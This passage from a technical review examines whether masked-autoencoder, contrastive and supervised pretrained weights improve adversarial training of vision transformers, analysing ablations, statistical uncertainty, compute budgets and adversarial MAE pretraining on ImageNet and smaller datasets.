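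Pretrained weights were not enough by themselves. Without gradient clipping, the gradients exploded at the start of training and ViT-B finished at 10% accuracy, which is what guessing gives with ten classes. Clipping shrinks any weight gradient g whose length exceeds 1:

$$g\;\leftarrow\;g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{1}{\|g\|_2}\right).$$

With it, the same model reached 48.33% under AutoAttack. Convolutional networks trained about equally well with and without clipping.

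The optimizer mattered less, but its effect was still noticeable. AdamW, the usual optimizer for ViTs, adapts the step size for each weight separately and gave 46.16% with a cyclic learning rate schedule. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't adapt step sizes this way, gave 49.06% with a learning rate that dropped in two late steps.

Mo and colleagues also weakened the attack in the first epochs by removing the perturbation from random patches and blocking some of the gradients through self-attention. On ImageNet, where they trained ViT-B for only ten epochs at 4/255, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 28.81% to 34.62%. They did not report repeated runs for any of these results, but the gains of three to six points from the training recipe alone are a useful comparison for the gains from pretraining.

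### The same training from different weights

For MAE, the most direct evidence is an ablation by Xu et al. They trained ViT-S on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a one-step attack at 4/255, starting from random weights, a public supervised checkpoint, or an MAE encoder pretrained for 800 epochs. You et al. compared random and MAE weights for ViT-B, training for 20 epochs with a five-step attack and a recipe adapted from Mo et al.

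A third experiment has no MAE model but independently checks supervised weights. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained ViT-S for 50 epochs with two steps of APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

In all three experiments the pretraining also used ImageNet, so no model trained on extra images. All three groups ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on the 5,000 validation images chosen by RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. The last column below is AutoAttack accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of a model's correct answers that stay correct under attack. All figures are percentages.

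| Adversarial training | Starting weights | Clean | AutoAttack | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 100 epochs, one step | random | 66.02 | 31.40 | 47.6 |
| ViT-S, 100 epochs, one step | supervised | 67.04 | 33.70 | 50.3 |
| ViT-S, 100 epochs, one step | MAE | 69.98 | 35.64 | 50.9 |
| ViT-S, 50 epochs, two steps | random | 61.5 | 31.8 | 51.7 |
| ViT-S, 50 epochs, two steps | supervised | 66.8 | 39.1 | 58.5 |
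| ViT-B, 20 epochs, five steps | random | 56.97 | 19.50 | 34.2 |
| ViT-B, 20 epochs, five steps | MAE | 69.67 | 34.56 | 49.6 |

MAE weights beat random weights by 4.24 points in the ViT-S experiment and by 15.06 points in the ViT-B experiment. The ViT-B gap also appears under attacks weaker than AutoAttack. Under ten-step PGD, for example, accuracy was 39.65% with MAE weights and 24.25% with random weights. The short training of 20 epochs probably explains much of the gap's size. The ViT-B that started from random weights classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly, which suggests that it was still far from fully trained.

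MAE's lead over supervised weights is smaller, at 1.94 points, and most of it comes from clean accuracy. An image counts toward robust accuracy under AutoAttack only if the model also classifies the unaltered version correctly, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times the share of correct answers that survive the attack. That share is about half for both models. With its own clean accuracy of 69.98% and the supervised model's share, the MAE-started model would have scored 35.18%, which accounts for 1.48 of the 1.94 points.

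This calculation may slightly understate MAE's benefit. The additional images that a better classifier gets right are probably difficult ones, which an attack should overturn easily, so keeping the surviving share at 50% while adding them may require some extra robustness. Still, the figures provide little evidence that MAE weights make individual predictions harder to attack than supervised weights do.

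### How certain is a two-point gain?

With 5,000 test images, each image accounts for 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. Consistent with this, every accuracy in Xu and colleagues' ablation is a multiple of 0.02. Under attack, the model started from MAE weights classified 1,782 images correctly, and the model started from supervised weights classified 1,685 correctly, a difference of 97.

A different draw of 5,000 images would have given different counts. If each model had its own independent sample, the standard error of the difference would be

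$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.3564\times0.6436+0.3370\times0.6630}{5000}}\approx0.0095,$$

or 0.95 points. The gain is about twice that, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 3.8 points. On this calculation the advantage is probably real, but it could be almost nothing or twice the reported size.

The calculation is too pessimistic, however, because both models faced the same images. Some photographs are easy for almost any robust classifier and some are hopeless for all of them. These images say nothing about which model is better, and they cancel out in a paired comparison. Let b be the number of images that only the MAE-started model withstands, and c the number that only the supervised one withstands. The standard error is then

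$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

The difference b − c is 97 regardless of the overlap, but the standard error depends on b + c, the number of images on which the models disagree. Two models whose successes were unrelated would disagree on about 45% of the images, which reproduces the standard error of 0.95 points. Two networks with the same architecture and training data should disagree less often. If they disagree on 15% of the images, with b = 424 and c = 327, the standard error falls to 0.55 points and the gain is 3.5 standard errors. At 25% disagreement, the gain is 2.7 standard errors. The ablation reports only totals, so the actual disagreement rate is unknown, but anyone with both models could count b and c in a single evaluation.

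A paired test would show which of these two networks is better on this kind of image. The more interesting claim, that MAE weights are a better start than supervised weights, also depends on how much accuracy varies between training runs. Another run would have a different image order and a different randomly initialized classification layer, and could reach a different accuracy.

Xu and colleagues trained ViT-S three times from their own adversarially pretrained weights. On ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.08 points for PGD accuracy and 0.14 for clean accuracy. If the MAE and supervised starts were equally stable, training noise would be small compared with the sampling error. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is imprecise. If the results are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, an estimate of 0.08 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.5.

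One-step training can also fail outright. One adversarially pretrained model in the same ablation suffered catastrophic overfitting and finished at 19.32%, so a small spread over three successful runs may understate the risk of failure. Repeating only the adversarial stage, even many times, would still test just one MAE checkpoint and one supervised checkpoint, so a full test would repeat the pretraining as well.

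None of this casts doubt on the gains over random weights. Even on the pessimistic calculation, MAE weights lead random weights by 4.5 standard errors for ViT-S and about 17 for ViT-B.

### The baselines depend on the recipe

In the two ViT-S experiments, random weights led to similar accuracy under AutoAttack, 31.40% and 31.8%. Supervised weights added 2.3 points for Xu and colleagues but 7.3 for Singh and colleagues. A 7.3-point gain in Xu and colleagues' experiment would have put supervised weights about three points ahead of MAE. The discrepancy weakens the case for MAE's lead more than sampling error does, because it suggests that the ranking could change with the training recipe.

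The recipes differ in several ways. Singh and colleagues used a stronger training attack and no augmentation beyond random cropping, while Xu and colleagues list heavy augmentation among their default settings for ImageNet. For one of their adversarially pretrained models, Xu and colleagues raised AutoAttack accuracy by 4.7 points just by replacing two-step PGD with two-step APGD. That gain is more than twice MAE's lead over supervised weights.

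Layer-wise decay is another candidate. Xu and colleagues list a default factor of 0.65, at which the early blocks learn very slowly. This suits an encoder whose early features are already good. It would severely handicap training from random weights, and might also hurt training from supervised weights if their early features need to change a lot to become robust. They list one set of defaults, and it isn't clear whether the factor applied to all three starting points.

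Their survey of earlier results gives another reason to doubt the random baseline. It includes two models of the same size that other groups trained with one-step attacks for 100 and 110 epochs, apparently from random weights. These models reached 36.56% and 37.90% under AutoAttack, both higher than the MAE-started model in the ablation. One group phased in its augmentation. The other used light augmentation, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a perturbation budget that grew during the first epochs. The better of the two models beat the ablation's random baseline by 6.5 points, more than the 4.24 points that MAE weights added.

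MAE weights might well improve those recipes too, but nobody tested this in these experiments. The ablation shows only that MAE weights were the best of three starting points under one recipe.

The ViT-B comparison has a related weakness, because You and colleagues trained both models with a version of a recipe that Mo and colleagues had developed mostly on pretrained models. A recipe tuned for random weights might have narrowed the gap.

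### Unequal computing budgets

Before adversarial training began, the MAE encoders had been pretrained for 800 epochs, while the randomly initialized networks had not been trained. Each MAE epoch takes little compute, but 800 epochs take a considerable amount.

Xu and colleagues estimated that, for ViT-S on ImageNet with four GPUs, 800 epochs of MAE pretraining take about 60 hours and 300 epochs of fast one-step adversarial training take about 46 hours. At that speed, the 100 epochs of adversarial training in the ablation take about 15 hours. Training from MAE weights therefore takes about 75 hours, including pretraining, while training from random weights takes about 15. In 75 hours, the randomly initialized model could have had almost 490 epochs of adversarial training.

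The imbalance looks smaller if one counts passes through the encoder, similar to how Singh and colleagues compare training compute. MAE's 800 epochs on a quarter of the patches amount to about 200 full passes per image. One hundred epochs of one-step adversarial training also take 200, since each epoch needs one pass to compute the attack and another to update the weights. MAE pretraining therefore doubles the number of passes for the ViT-S run and raises it from 120 to 320 for the ViT-B run. The count ignores the decoder and image loading time, which may explain part of the difference from the clock times.

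A convention in this literature partly corrects for the imbalance by comparing models pretrained for 800 epochs and fine-tuned for 100 with models trained from random weights for 300. Xu and colleagues follow it in some of their comparisons, but in the ablation, the model trained from random weights got only 100 epochs.

Extra adversarial training would probably help the random start on ImageNet. If pretraining helps mainly by teaching a ViT how patches relate to each other, its advantage should be largest early on, before a randomly initialized model has learned the same from attacked images. Even a model that starts from supervised weights can improve well beyond 50 epochs. Singh and colleagues raised such a ViT-S from 39.2% to 44.0% under AutoAttack by training for 300 epochs instead of 50, with heavy augmentation. They also cite another group's ViT-B that reached 53.5% after 300 epochs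 of adversarial training, seemingly without pretraining, compared with 50.02% for their own ViT-B after 50 epochs from supervised weights. The 19.50% that You and colleagues measured from random weights therefore seems to reflect an early stage of training, and they acknowledge that longer schedules elsewhere had produced much higher robustness.

Longer training helps much less on small datasets. Mo and colleagues extended training from 40 to 80 epochs and found no benefit, and possibly some harm. Singh and colleagues dispute this as a general rule, citing their ImageNet results. The two findings are compatible if a network quickly learns all it can from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

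MAE weights can keep their advantage over random weights even when the random start trains for longer. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Xu and colleagues, a ViT-S adversarially trained from random weights for 300 epochs reached 26.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one started from MAE weights reached 50.49% after 100 epochs. Their CIFAR-10 experiments also used five million generated images, which would explain some of the gap if the random start did not have access to them.

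Whether pretraining should count toward the compute budget depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer who downloads a public MAE checkpoint spends no compute on pretraining, and Xu and colleagues point out that a single pretrained encoder can serve many fine-tuning runs. For this engineer, the comparison with unequal total compute is the relevant one. Showing that masked pretraining is a better use of compute than more adversarial training would require training from each starting point for several lengths of time and plotting robust accuracy against total compute, including pretraining.

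### Why the ranking can reverse

Huang and colleagues found that MAE models were less robust than supervised ones after ordinary fine-tuning. In Xu and colleagues' ablation, adversarial training worked better from MAE weights than from supervised weights. These results don't contradict each other, but the model sizes and budgets differ, so they don't show that adversarial training alone reversed the ranking.

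Adversarial training penalizes the classifier for relying on fragile features, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place. It may therefore remove MAE's dependence on fine detail while keeping the rest of what the encoder has learned. This would also explain why MAE's advantage is mainly in clean accuracy. Nobody has checked this directly, for example by repeating Huang and colleagues' frequency-filtering test on the models started from MAE and supervised weights after adversarial training.

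Mo and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch for supervised pretraining. Earlier work had found that it did little for the robustness of ViTs trained only on unaltered images, but it made a large difference when they were trained adversarially.

Singh and colleagues attribute the benefit of supervised weights to their low initial loss on unaltered images, which helps early in adversarial training. MAE's benefit must come from its features instead. A MAE encoder is pretrained without labels and starts with a random classification layer, so its first predictions are no better than chance.

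A stronger ordinary classifier is not always a better starting point for adversarial training. Singh and colleagues also tried weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K and, like Mo and colleagues, found no additional robustness. An engineer choosing a checkpoint for adversarial training therefore learns little from its clean accuracy or from attacking it after ordinary fine-tuning. A short adversarial training run from each candidate would be more informative, although it would favor the weights that improve fastest early on.

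## Large benchmarks that include SimMIM, CLIP and contrastive weights

Most of the evidence for initializing adversarial training with MAE weights comes from a few runs of plain ViTs on ImageNet. Two large benchmarks widen the comparison. One includes adversarial training on ImageNet from SimMIM and CLIP weights, and the other adapts MAE, DINO, CLIP and supervised weights to six small datasets.

### SimMIM and CLIP on ImageNet

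Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) evaluated 55 ImageNet classifiers in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They mostly compared architectures, but in one smaller experiment they varied the starting weights for adversarial training of ViT-B and Swin-B. Swin-B is a transformer of similar size to ViT-B that computes self-attention within small windows and merges neighboring patches in its deeper layers.

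Swin-B started from random, supervised ImageNet-21K, or SimMIM weights. ViT-B started from random weights or from CLIP's image encoder. CLIP is a contrastive method that trains an image network and a text network to give a photograph and its caption similar features. Liu and colleagues chose SimMIM over MAE because SimMIM works with Swin, which did better than ViT in their adversarial training.

Every run used three-step PGD at 4/255 as the training attack, along with heavy augmentation. Training from random weights lasted 300 epochs. The percentages below are for 1,000 random validation images, with attacks at the same budget. The last column is again AutoAttack accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

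| Network | Starting weights | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | random | 76.6 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 74.8 |
| Swin-B | supervised, ImageNet-21K | 77.5 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 74.1 |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2 | 59.1 | 55.9 | 72.4 |
| ViT-B | random | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 66.5 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 62.0 |

The table leaves out the single-step FGSM results because they are unreliable. Liu and colleagues report 63.2% in one place and 73.4% in another for Swin-B trained from random weights.

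Xu and colleagues say that in this experiment, models pretrained on ImageNet-21K with SimMIM did about as well as models trained from scratch. This merges the ImageNet-21K run and the SimMIM run, which started from different weights. Liu and colleagues don't state which images the SimMIM weights were pretrained on. Xu and colleagues also say that CLIP pretraining lowered robustness in some configurations, which is correct, but the experiment has only one CLIP configuration.

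The SimMIM deficit of 1.4 points amounts to 14 of the 1,000 test images. If the two models had been tested on independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 2.9. In a paired comparison where the models disagreed on 15% of the images, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points, and the difference would still not be statistically significant. SimMIM weights could therefore help a little, but even the wider interval excludes a gain as large as the 4.24 points that MAE weights gave ViT-S over random weights.

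The training curves are more informative than the final scores. Liu and colleagues tracked accuracy under ten-step PGD during training and found that starting from ImageNet-21K weights sped up training considerably, but by epoch 100 that model was only about as robust as the one trained from random weights. The curve for the SimMIM weights stayed close to the curve for random weights, and they conclude that SimMIM's features don't help adversarial training.

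This result fits poorly with the idea that masked pretraining helps a transformer by teaching it how patches relate to each other. Swin may benefit less from this because its windows already limit each patch to attending to nearby patches. The learning rate may also have been high enough to overwrite the SimMIM features early in training. But the ImageNet-21K weights did speed up training, apparently under the same settings, so overwriting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Running the experiment on ViT-B with both SimMIM and MAE weights would show whether the architecture or the pretraining method is responsible.

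CLIP's deficit of 6.9 points is about three standard errors even on the pessimistic calculation. If the CLIP-started model had matched the random start's surviving share, it would have scored 45.9%. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for 3.8 points of the deficit, and a lower surviving share accounts for the other 3.1. Liu and colleagues think that adversarial training had to rebuild the image encoder because they had detached it from the text encoder. Training length is a possible confounder, because they don't state how long the runs from pretrained weights lasted, and the CLIP run may have been shorter than 300 epochs.

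The rest of the training recipe mattered more than the starting weights for the Swin models. The best pretrained weights raised Swin-B's AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.1 points. On the smaller Swin-S, softened labels, averaging the weights over training and two kinds of augmentation together raised accuracy from 48.7% to 55.6%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, contributed 5.2 points of that gain.

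### Long training from random weights

These random baselines beat the MAE-started models in the earlier comparisons. ViT-B trained from random weights for 300 epochs reached 49.7% under AutoAttack, while You and colleagues' MAE-started model reached 34.56% after 20 epochs. Liu and colleagues' ViT-S reached 43.7% from random weights, compared with 35.64% for the MAE-started model in Xu and colleagues' ablation. The test images differ, but not enough to explain gaps of 15 and 8 points.

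Training from random weights also took more compute, with 1,200 passes per image over the 300 epochs, compared with 320 and 400 for the two MAE runs, including pretraining. Masked pretraining could thus reduce the compute needed to reach moderate robustness without raising the robustness that a ViT can eventually reach.

Supervised weights are a useful reference point because Singh and colleagues tested them on several architectures for the same 50 epochs. They trained a standard ViT-S and one with a convolutional stem, which replaces the single step of cutting the image into patches with four small convolutional layers. They also trained ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network of similar size. The attacks below use budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 75 for l1, which limits the sum of absolute pixel changes. Training used only l-infinity attacks.

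| Network | Starting weights | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | random | 61.5 | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | supervised | 66.8 | 39.1 | 34.5 | 12.6 |
| ViT-S with stem | random | 62.8 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 |
| ViT-S with stem | supervised | 71.2 | 44.3 | 47.1 | 23.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | random | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | supervised | 69.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 18.9 |

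Supervised weights added 4.5 points under l-infinity attacks for ConvNeXt-T, 7.3 for ViT-S and 9.9 for the ViT with the stem. The larger gain for ViT-S than for ConvNeXt-T would fit the idea that pretraining partly makes up for a ViT's missing locality, but the ViT with the stem gained the most despite having some locality built in. Its supervised weights had also received an extra 100 epochs of ordinary training after Singh and colleagues added the stem, so the differences in gains may not be due to architecture alone.

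For the standard ViT-S, starting from supervised weights raised l-infinity accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy under the two attack types not used in training. Testing only l-infinity attacks would not have shown this drop. MAE weights would be worth testing for the same pattern.

The initial weights can also determine whether a training recipe works. Singh and colleagues found that training a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation failed from random weights but succeeded from supervised weights, where the augmentation raised l-infinity accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%. However, Liu and colleagues trained larger ConvNeXts with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs, apparently from random weights, so the failure depends on the rest of the recipe.

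### Fine detail before and after adversarial training

Liu and colleagues provide some indirect support for the idea that adversarial training removes MAE's reliance on fine detail. They passed each image through a series of low-pass filters, which remove high frequencies, and recorded the narrowest frequency band that still allowed a correct classification. The required band, averaged over the images each model classified correctly, was 28.5 for an ordinarily trained ViT-B and 21.3 for an adversarially trained one. It also fell for Swin-B, from 28.1 to 21.6, and for every other architecture they tested.

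Adversarially trained classifiers therefore need less high-frequency information, although the published measurements don't include any that started from SimMIM or MAE weights.

The benchmark also includes MAE and MoCo v3 models with ordinary fine-tuning only, but it provides little evidence on how the two compare. Liu and colleagues report in the main text that MAE made ViTs less robust, especially at larger budgets, but write in the appendix that MAE made them more robust. Their MoCo v3 model is a ResNet-50, so it differs from the MAE models in architecture as well as pretraining.

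### MAE, DINO and CLIP on small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet et al., 2025) compares MAE more directly with another method of pretraining without labels. Heuillet and colleagues adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small datasets of flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, satellite images and everyday objects. The training sets have 1,020 to 6,922 images.

Several of the networks are ViT-Bs with 16-pixel patches. Three of these were pretrained only on ImageNet, one with supervision, one with MAE and one with DINO. DINO uses self-distillation across different views of the same image. It belongs with the contrastive methods because it compares views and reconstructs nothing, although it doesn't push different images apart.

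Heuillet and colleagues trained every network for 50 epochs with two losses, using ten-step APGD at 4/255 to find the attacked image x′. The first was the usual cross-entropy on x′. The second was TRADES, which applies cross-entropy to the unaltered image x and adds a penalty when the model's predicted probabilities f(x) and f(x′) differ:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),\qquad \beta=1.$$

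KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The evaluation covered five conditions on each dataset: clean images, common corruptions, and l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks. Heuillet and colleagues add up the resulting 30 accuracies, and dividing their sums by 30 gives these mean accuracies, in percent.

| ViT-B starting weights | Pretraining data | Cross-entropy | TRADES |
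|---|---|---|---|
| supervised | ImageNet | 37.7 | 41.7 |
| MAE | ImageNet | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 22.1 | 17.8 |
| supervised | ImageNet-21K | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| supervised, two stages | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| CLIP | LAION-2B (captioned web images) | 28.5 | 42.8 |
| CLIP, then supervised | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 19.4 | 50.8 |

Two of the five conditions involve no attack, so these figures are not robust accuracies in the usual sense. The attacks may also be weaker than full AutoAttack, because the description suggests that each test image was subjected to only one of the four attacks, in rotation. The figures are therefore useful for comparing starting weights within this benchmark, but not for comparison with results elsewhere.

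MAE leads DINO by 13 points with cross-entropy and by almost 19 with TRADES. Both use the same architecture, pretraining images and number of adversarial epochs, but their learning rates and weight decay differ because Heuillet and colleagues tuned these separately for each network, loss and dataset. Separate tuning avoids favoring one kind of weights, but each search had only 140 minutes of computation. Few ViT-B runs with ten-step attacks fit into that time, so a low score might reflect an unlucky search. The 31-point difference between the two losses for CLIP with a supervised stage makes this a real concern. DINO scored poorly with both losses, so bad luck is a less likely explanation for its result.

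The supervised ImageNet weights beat MAE by about two points with cross-entropy and five with TRADES, whereas Xu and colleagues found the opposite order on ImageNet. Dataset size could explain the difference, since the flower dataset has ten training images per class and ImageNet has more than a thousand. Supervised features already separate many kinds of object, but a MAE encoder has to learn to do that from the new labels.

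Results with frozen encoders fit this explanation. When adversarial training with TRADES updated only the final linear layer, the supervised ViT-B reached a mean accuracy of 14.5% and MAE reached 2.9%. Random guessing would give about 1.8%.

Heuillet and colleagues recommend training only the final layer as a low-compute way to predict which weights will do well in full adversarial fine-tuning, but this method predicts MAE's results badly. On their rank-based score with TRADES, MAE came 76th of 80 configurations when only the last layer was trained, 72nd after 5 epochs of full training, and 38th after 50. Choosing a checkpoint from a short trial run can therefore mean rejecting MAE weights that would do reasonably well with more training, at least on small datasets.

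CLIP's results depend on the loss. It scores nine points below the supervised ImageNet weights with cross-entropy but one point above them with TRADES. Liu and colleagues also found CLIP weak with cross-entropy. The image encoder is used without the text encoder in both cases, so their separation can't by itself explain the weak results. TRADES may preserve more of CLIP's features because part of its loss is ordinary classification of unaltered images.

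One masked model, EVA-02 Base, did much better than all the ViT-Bs in the table, reaching 43.9% with cross-entropy and 58.7% with TRADES. It learns to predict the features that a CLIP-type network computes for the hidden patches, so its targets come from a second trained network, as they do for the masked models that beat MAE after ordinary fine-tuning. It also has a modified architecture, smaller patches and pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection, any of which might account for its lead. Still, its results show that masked pretraining can produce a strong starting point for adversarial fine-tuning.

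Neither benchmark runs adversarial training from BEiT, MoCo v3 or DINOv2 weights. Their only comparison of masked image modeling with self-distillation on the same architecture and pretraining images is therefore between MAE and DINO, and MAE does better.

### Why a leaderboard can't isolate the starting weights

The RobustBench leaderboard collects many more models than any single study could train, but it is hard to compare pretraining methods with it because it standardizes only evaluation. The benchmark paper *RobustBench* explains that AutoAttack tests every model, the rules restrict which kinds of model may enter, and outside researchers can submit adaptive attacks when AutoAttack's result looks too high. Each row lists a model's clean and robust accuracy, its architecture, its publication venue and whether it used extra data, but has no separate entry for the starting weights.

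A comparison by Liu and colleagues shows how a robustness ranking could mislead readers about the effect of pretraining. Their best classifier, Swin-L, scored 62.3% under AutoAttack, while XCiT-L, an earlier RobustBench transformer of about the same size, scored 49.6%. Pretraining may explain little of this 12.7-point gap. Swin-L apparently started from ImageNet-21K weights, but in their own experiment on Swin-B, the same kind of start added 0.1 points. The two large models also differ in architecture and training recipe. XCiT-L was trained with light augmentation and strong weight decay, and Swin-L with heavy augmentation and no weight decay.

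Larger training runs introduce more differences between models. AdvXL, a 2024 method that Xu and colleagues cite for making adversarial training efficient on web-scale datasets, changes the amount of training data as well as the procedure. An engineer can't tell from such a model's high score whether its starting weights would help on ImageNet alone.

Measuring the effect of SimMIM or MAE weights from a leaderboard requires pairs of entries that differ only in their initial weights, but researchers have little reason to submit the weaker entry in such a pair.

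## Adversarial masked autoencoders that attack the reconstruction loss

The MAE and SimMIM encoders in these comparisons learned from unaltered images, so any training against attacks came later, during fine-tuning. Adversarial pretraining introduces attacks before labels are involved, and it predates MAE. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested it on several label-free tasks, including Selfie, in which a network chooses from a set of candidate patches the one that fits a hole in the image. After adversarial fine-tuning, the best model pretrained on Selfie alone beat plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 3.83 points in robust accuracy and 1.3 points in clean accuracy. Most of the robustness came from fine-tuning, and robust pretraining mainly made fine-tuning faster.

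In 2022, Qi and Shah described masked image modeling for vision transformers as an emerging problem and reviewed adversarial approaches to it. Two attempts from 2023 applied adversarial pretraining to MAE. One then used ordinary fine-tuning, and the other used adversarial fine-tuning.

### An attack that needs no labels

PGD normally raises a classification loss, which requires a correct label and a model that outputs classes. A masked autoencoder has neither during pretraining, but it does have a reconstruction loss, which compares its prediction with the original image. The attacker can therefore search for the small change to the visible patches that most increases the error in predicting the hidden ones.

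One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random mask, as in ordinary MAE pretraining.
2. Run the encoder and decoder on the visible patches and compute the error on the hidden ones.
3. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to the visible pixels, shift them in the direction that raises the error, and stay within the budget ε. A multi-step attack repeats this.
4. Run the model on the perturbed patches and update its weights so that its output moves closer to the original, unperturbed pixels.

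As a min-max problem, this is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,M}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S_M}\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big\|\hat x_i(\delta)-x_i\big\|_2^2\right],\qquad \hat x(\delta)=h\big(E((x+\delta)_{\text{visible}})\big).$$

M is again the set of hidden patches, x_i the true pixels of hidden patch i, E the encoder and h the decoder. The set 𝒮_M contains every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than ε and leaves the hidden patches unchanged. The formula has the same structure as the one for ordinary adversarial training, with clean pixels in place of the label.

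Perturbing the hidden patches would be pointless because MAE's encoder never receives them, so the perturbation could only change the reconstruction target. Xu and colleagues' written objective measures the attack's error against the clean image x, but their pseudocode measures it against x + δ. The two agree if the error covers only hidden patches and δ is zero there. If the error also covered visible patches, the attack in the pseudocode could raise it just by changing the target.

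### A worked example with one pixel

Suppose a model predicts one hidden pixel value u from one visible value v by multiplying v by a weight w. Both values are 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 0.8. The prediction is 0.4 and the squared error is 0.0100. The gradient of the error with respect to the visible value is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v}(u-wv)^2=-2w(u-wv)=-2\times0.8\times0.1=-0.16.$$

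The sign is negative, so the attacker lowers v. With a budget of 8/255, v falls to about 0.4686, the prediction falls to 0.3749, and the error rises to about 0.0156. Raising v by the same amount would reduce the error to 0.0056. A random shift of up to 8/255 in either direction raises the average error to only 0.0102, so the direction of the change matters much more than its size.

Training then adjusts w to reduce the error at the perturbed value, with 0.5 still as the target. For a linear model with several visible values v_j, the worst error the attacker can cause is

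$$\Big(\big|u-\sum_j w_jv_j\big|+\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|\Big)^2.$$

The second term penalizes large weights, including those of opposite sign that cancel on clean images. For example, a model can predict a hidden pixel on a smooth ramp from dark to light by averaging the neighbors on either side, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or by extrapolating from two pixels on one side, with weights of 2 and −1. Both predictions are exact on the clean image. Under attack, the average is off by ε and the extrapolation by 3ε, which gives squared errors of about 0.0010 and 0.0089 when ε = 8/255.

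Extrapolation depends on the difference between adjacent pixels, which is high-frequency detail, so attacking the reconstruction should discourage the reliance on high frequencies that Huang and colleagues found in MAE. But a real encoder is far from linear, and the objective doesn't include class labels. A perturbation that makes the classifier mistake one dog breed for another might hardly affect the predicted pixels, in which case pretraining would do little to make the encoder resist it.

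### Adversarial pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues call their version adversarial BERT pretraining because they use "BERT pretraining" to mean masked image modeling. It runs four attack steps on the visible patches and alternates the attacked images with MAE's usual clean ones. They describe the attack as standard l-infinity PGD, but their published update adds the raw gradient times a step size, without a sign function or clipping, and they give no perturbation budget. The strength of the pretraining attack is therefore unclear from their description.

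They then fine-tuned on unaltered images and compared the result with plain MAE. The budgets below apply to every attack except C&W, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset and budget | Pretraining | Clean | PGD | Momentum | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1/255 | MAE | 83.6 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 83.7 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
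| DTD, 4/255 | MAE | 72.4 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 5.2 |
| DTD, 4/255 | adversarial | 70.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 37.5 | 9.1 |
| CUB200, 4/255 | MAE | 81.8 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.4 | 0.2 |
| CUB200, 4/255 | adversarial | 78.0 | 24.3 | 26.1 | 35.8 | 5.4 |

On ImageNet, adversarial pretraining made harmful perturbations harder for PGD to find, but they still existed for practically every image. It made MAE about as robust as the supervised model that had no adversarial training.

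Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains under C&W and AutoAttack were small because these attacks generate perturbations differently from PGD, the kind of attack used in pretraining. This may be why the gains differ, but it doesn't make the defense adequate. An attacker can use any method, and two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD.

The result is unsurprising, because ordinary fine-tuning gave the model no reason to keep whatever stability it had gained.

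Results on the smaller datasets look better for adversarial pretraining, which raised AutoAttack accuracy by 3.9 points on DTD and 5.2 on CUB200. On CUB200, it even beat the perceptual loss under both PGD and AutoAttack. But plain MAE's scores are suspiciously high. It kept 39.4% accuracy under PGD on DTD, although the attack budget was four times the one that reduced it to 1.9% on ImageNet. DTD has only 47 classes, so an attacker has fewer wrong answers to aim for, but the attacks may also have been less effective on these datasets. Adversarial pretraining also lowered accuracy under C&W on DTD by 5.9 points, so the direction of its effect depends on the attack.

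Huang and colleagues were surprised that clean and robust accuracy rose together on ImageNet, since adversarial training usually improves one while lowering the other. Clean accuracy rose by only 0.1 points on ImageNet, however, and it fell by 2.0 points on DTD and 3.8 points on CUB200.

### Adversarial pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning

A conference poster, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness by Adversarial Pre-training* (2023), introduced Adv-MAE, which also attacks the reconstruction loss but uses adversarial fine-tuning afterward. Compared with pretraining on clean images, Adv-MAE raised accuracy under attack by 3.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 points on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 images in 200 classes. It also raised clean accuracy by 4.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.74 points on Tiny ImageNet.

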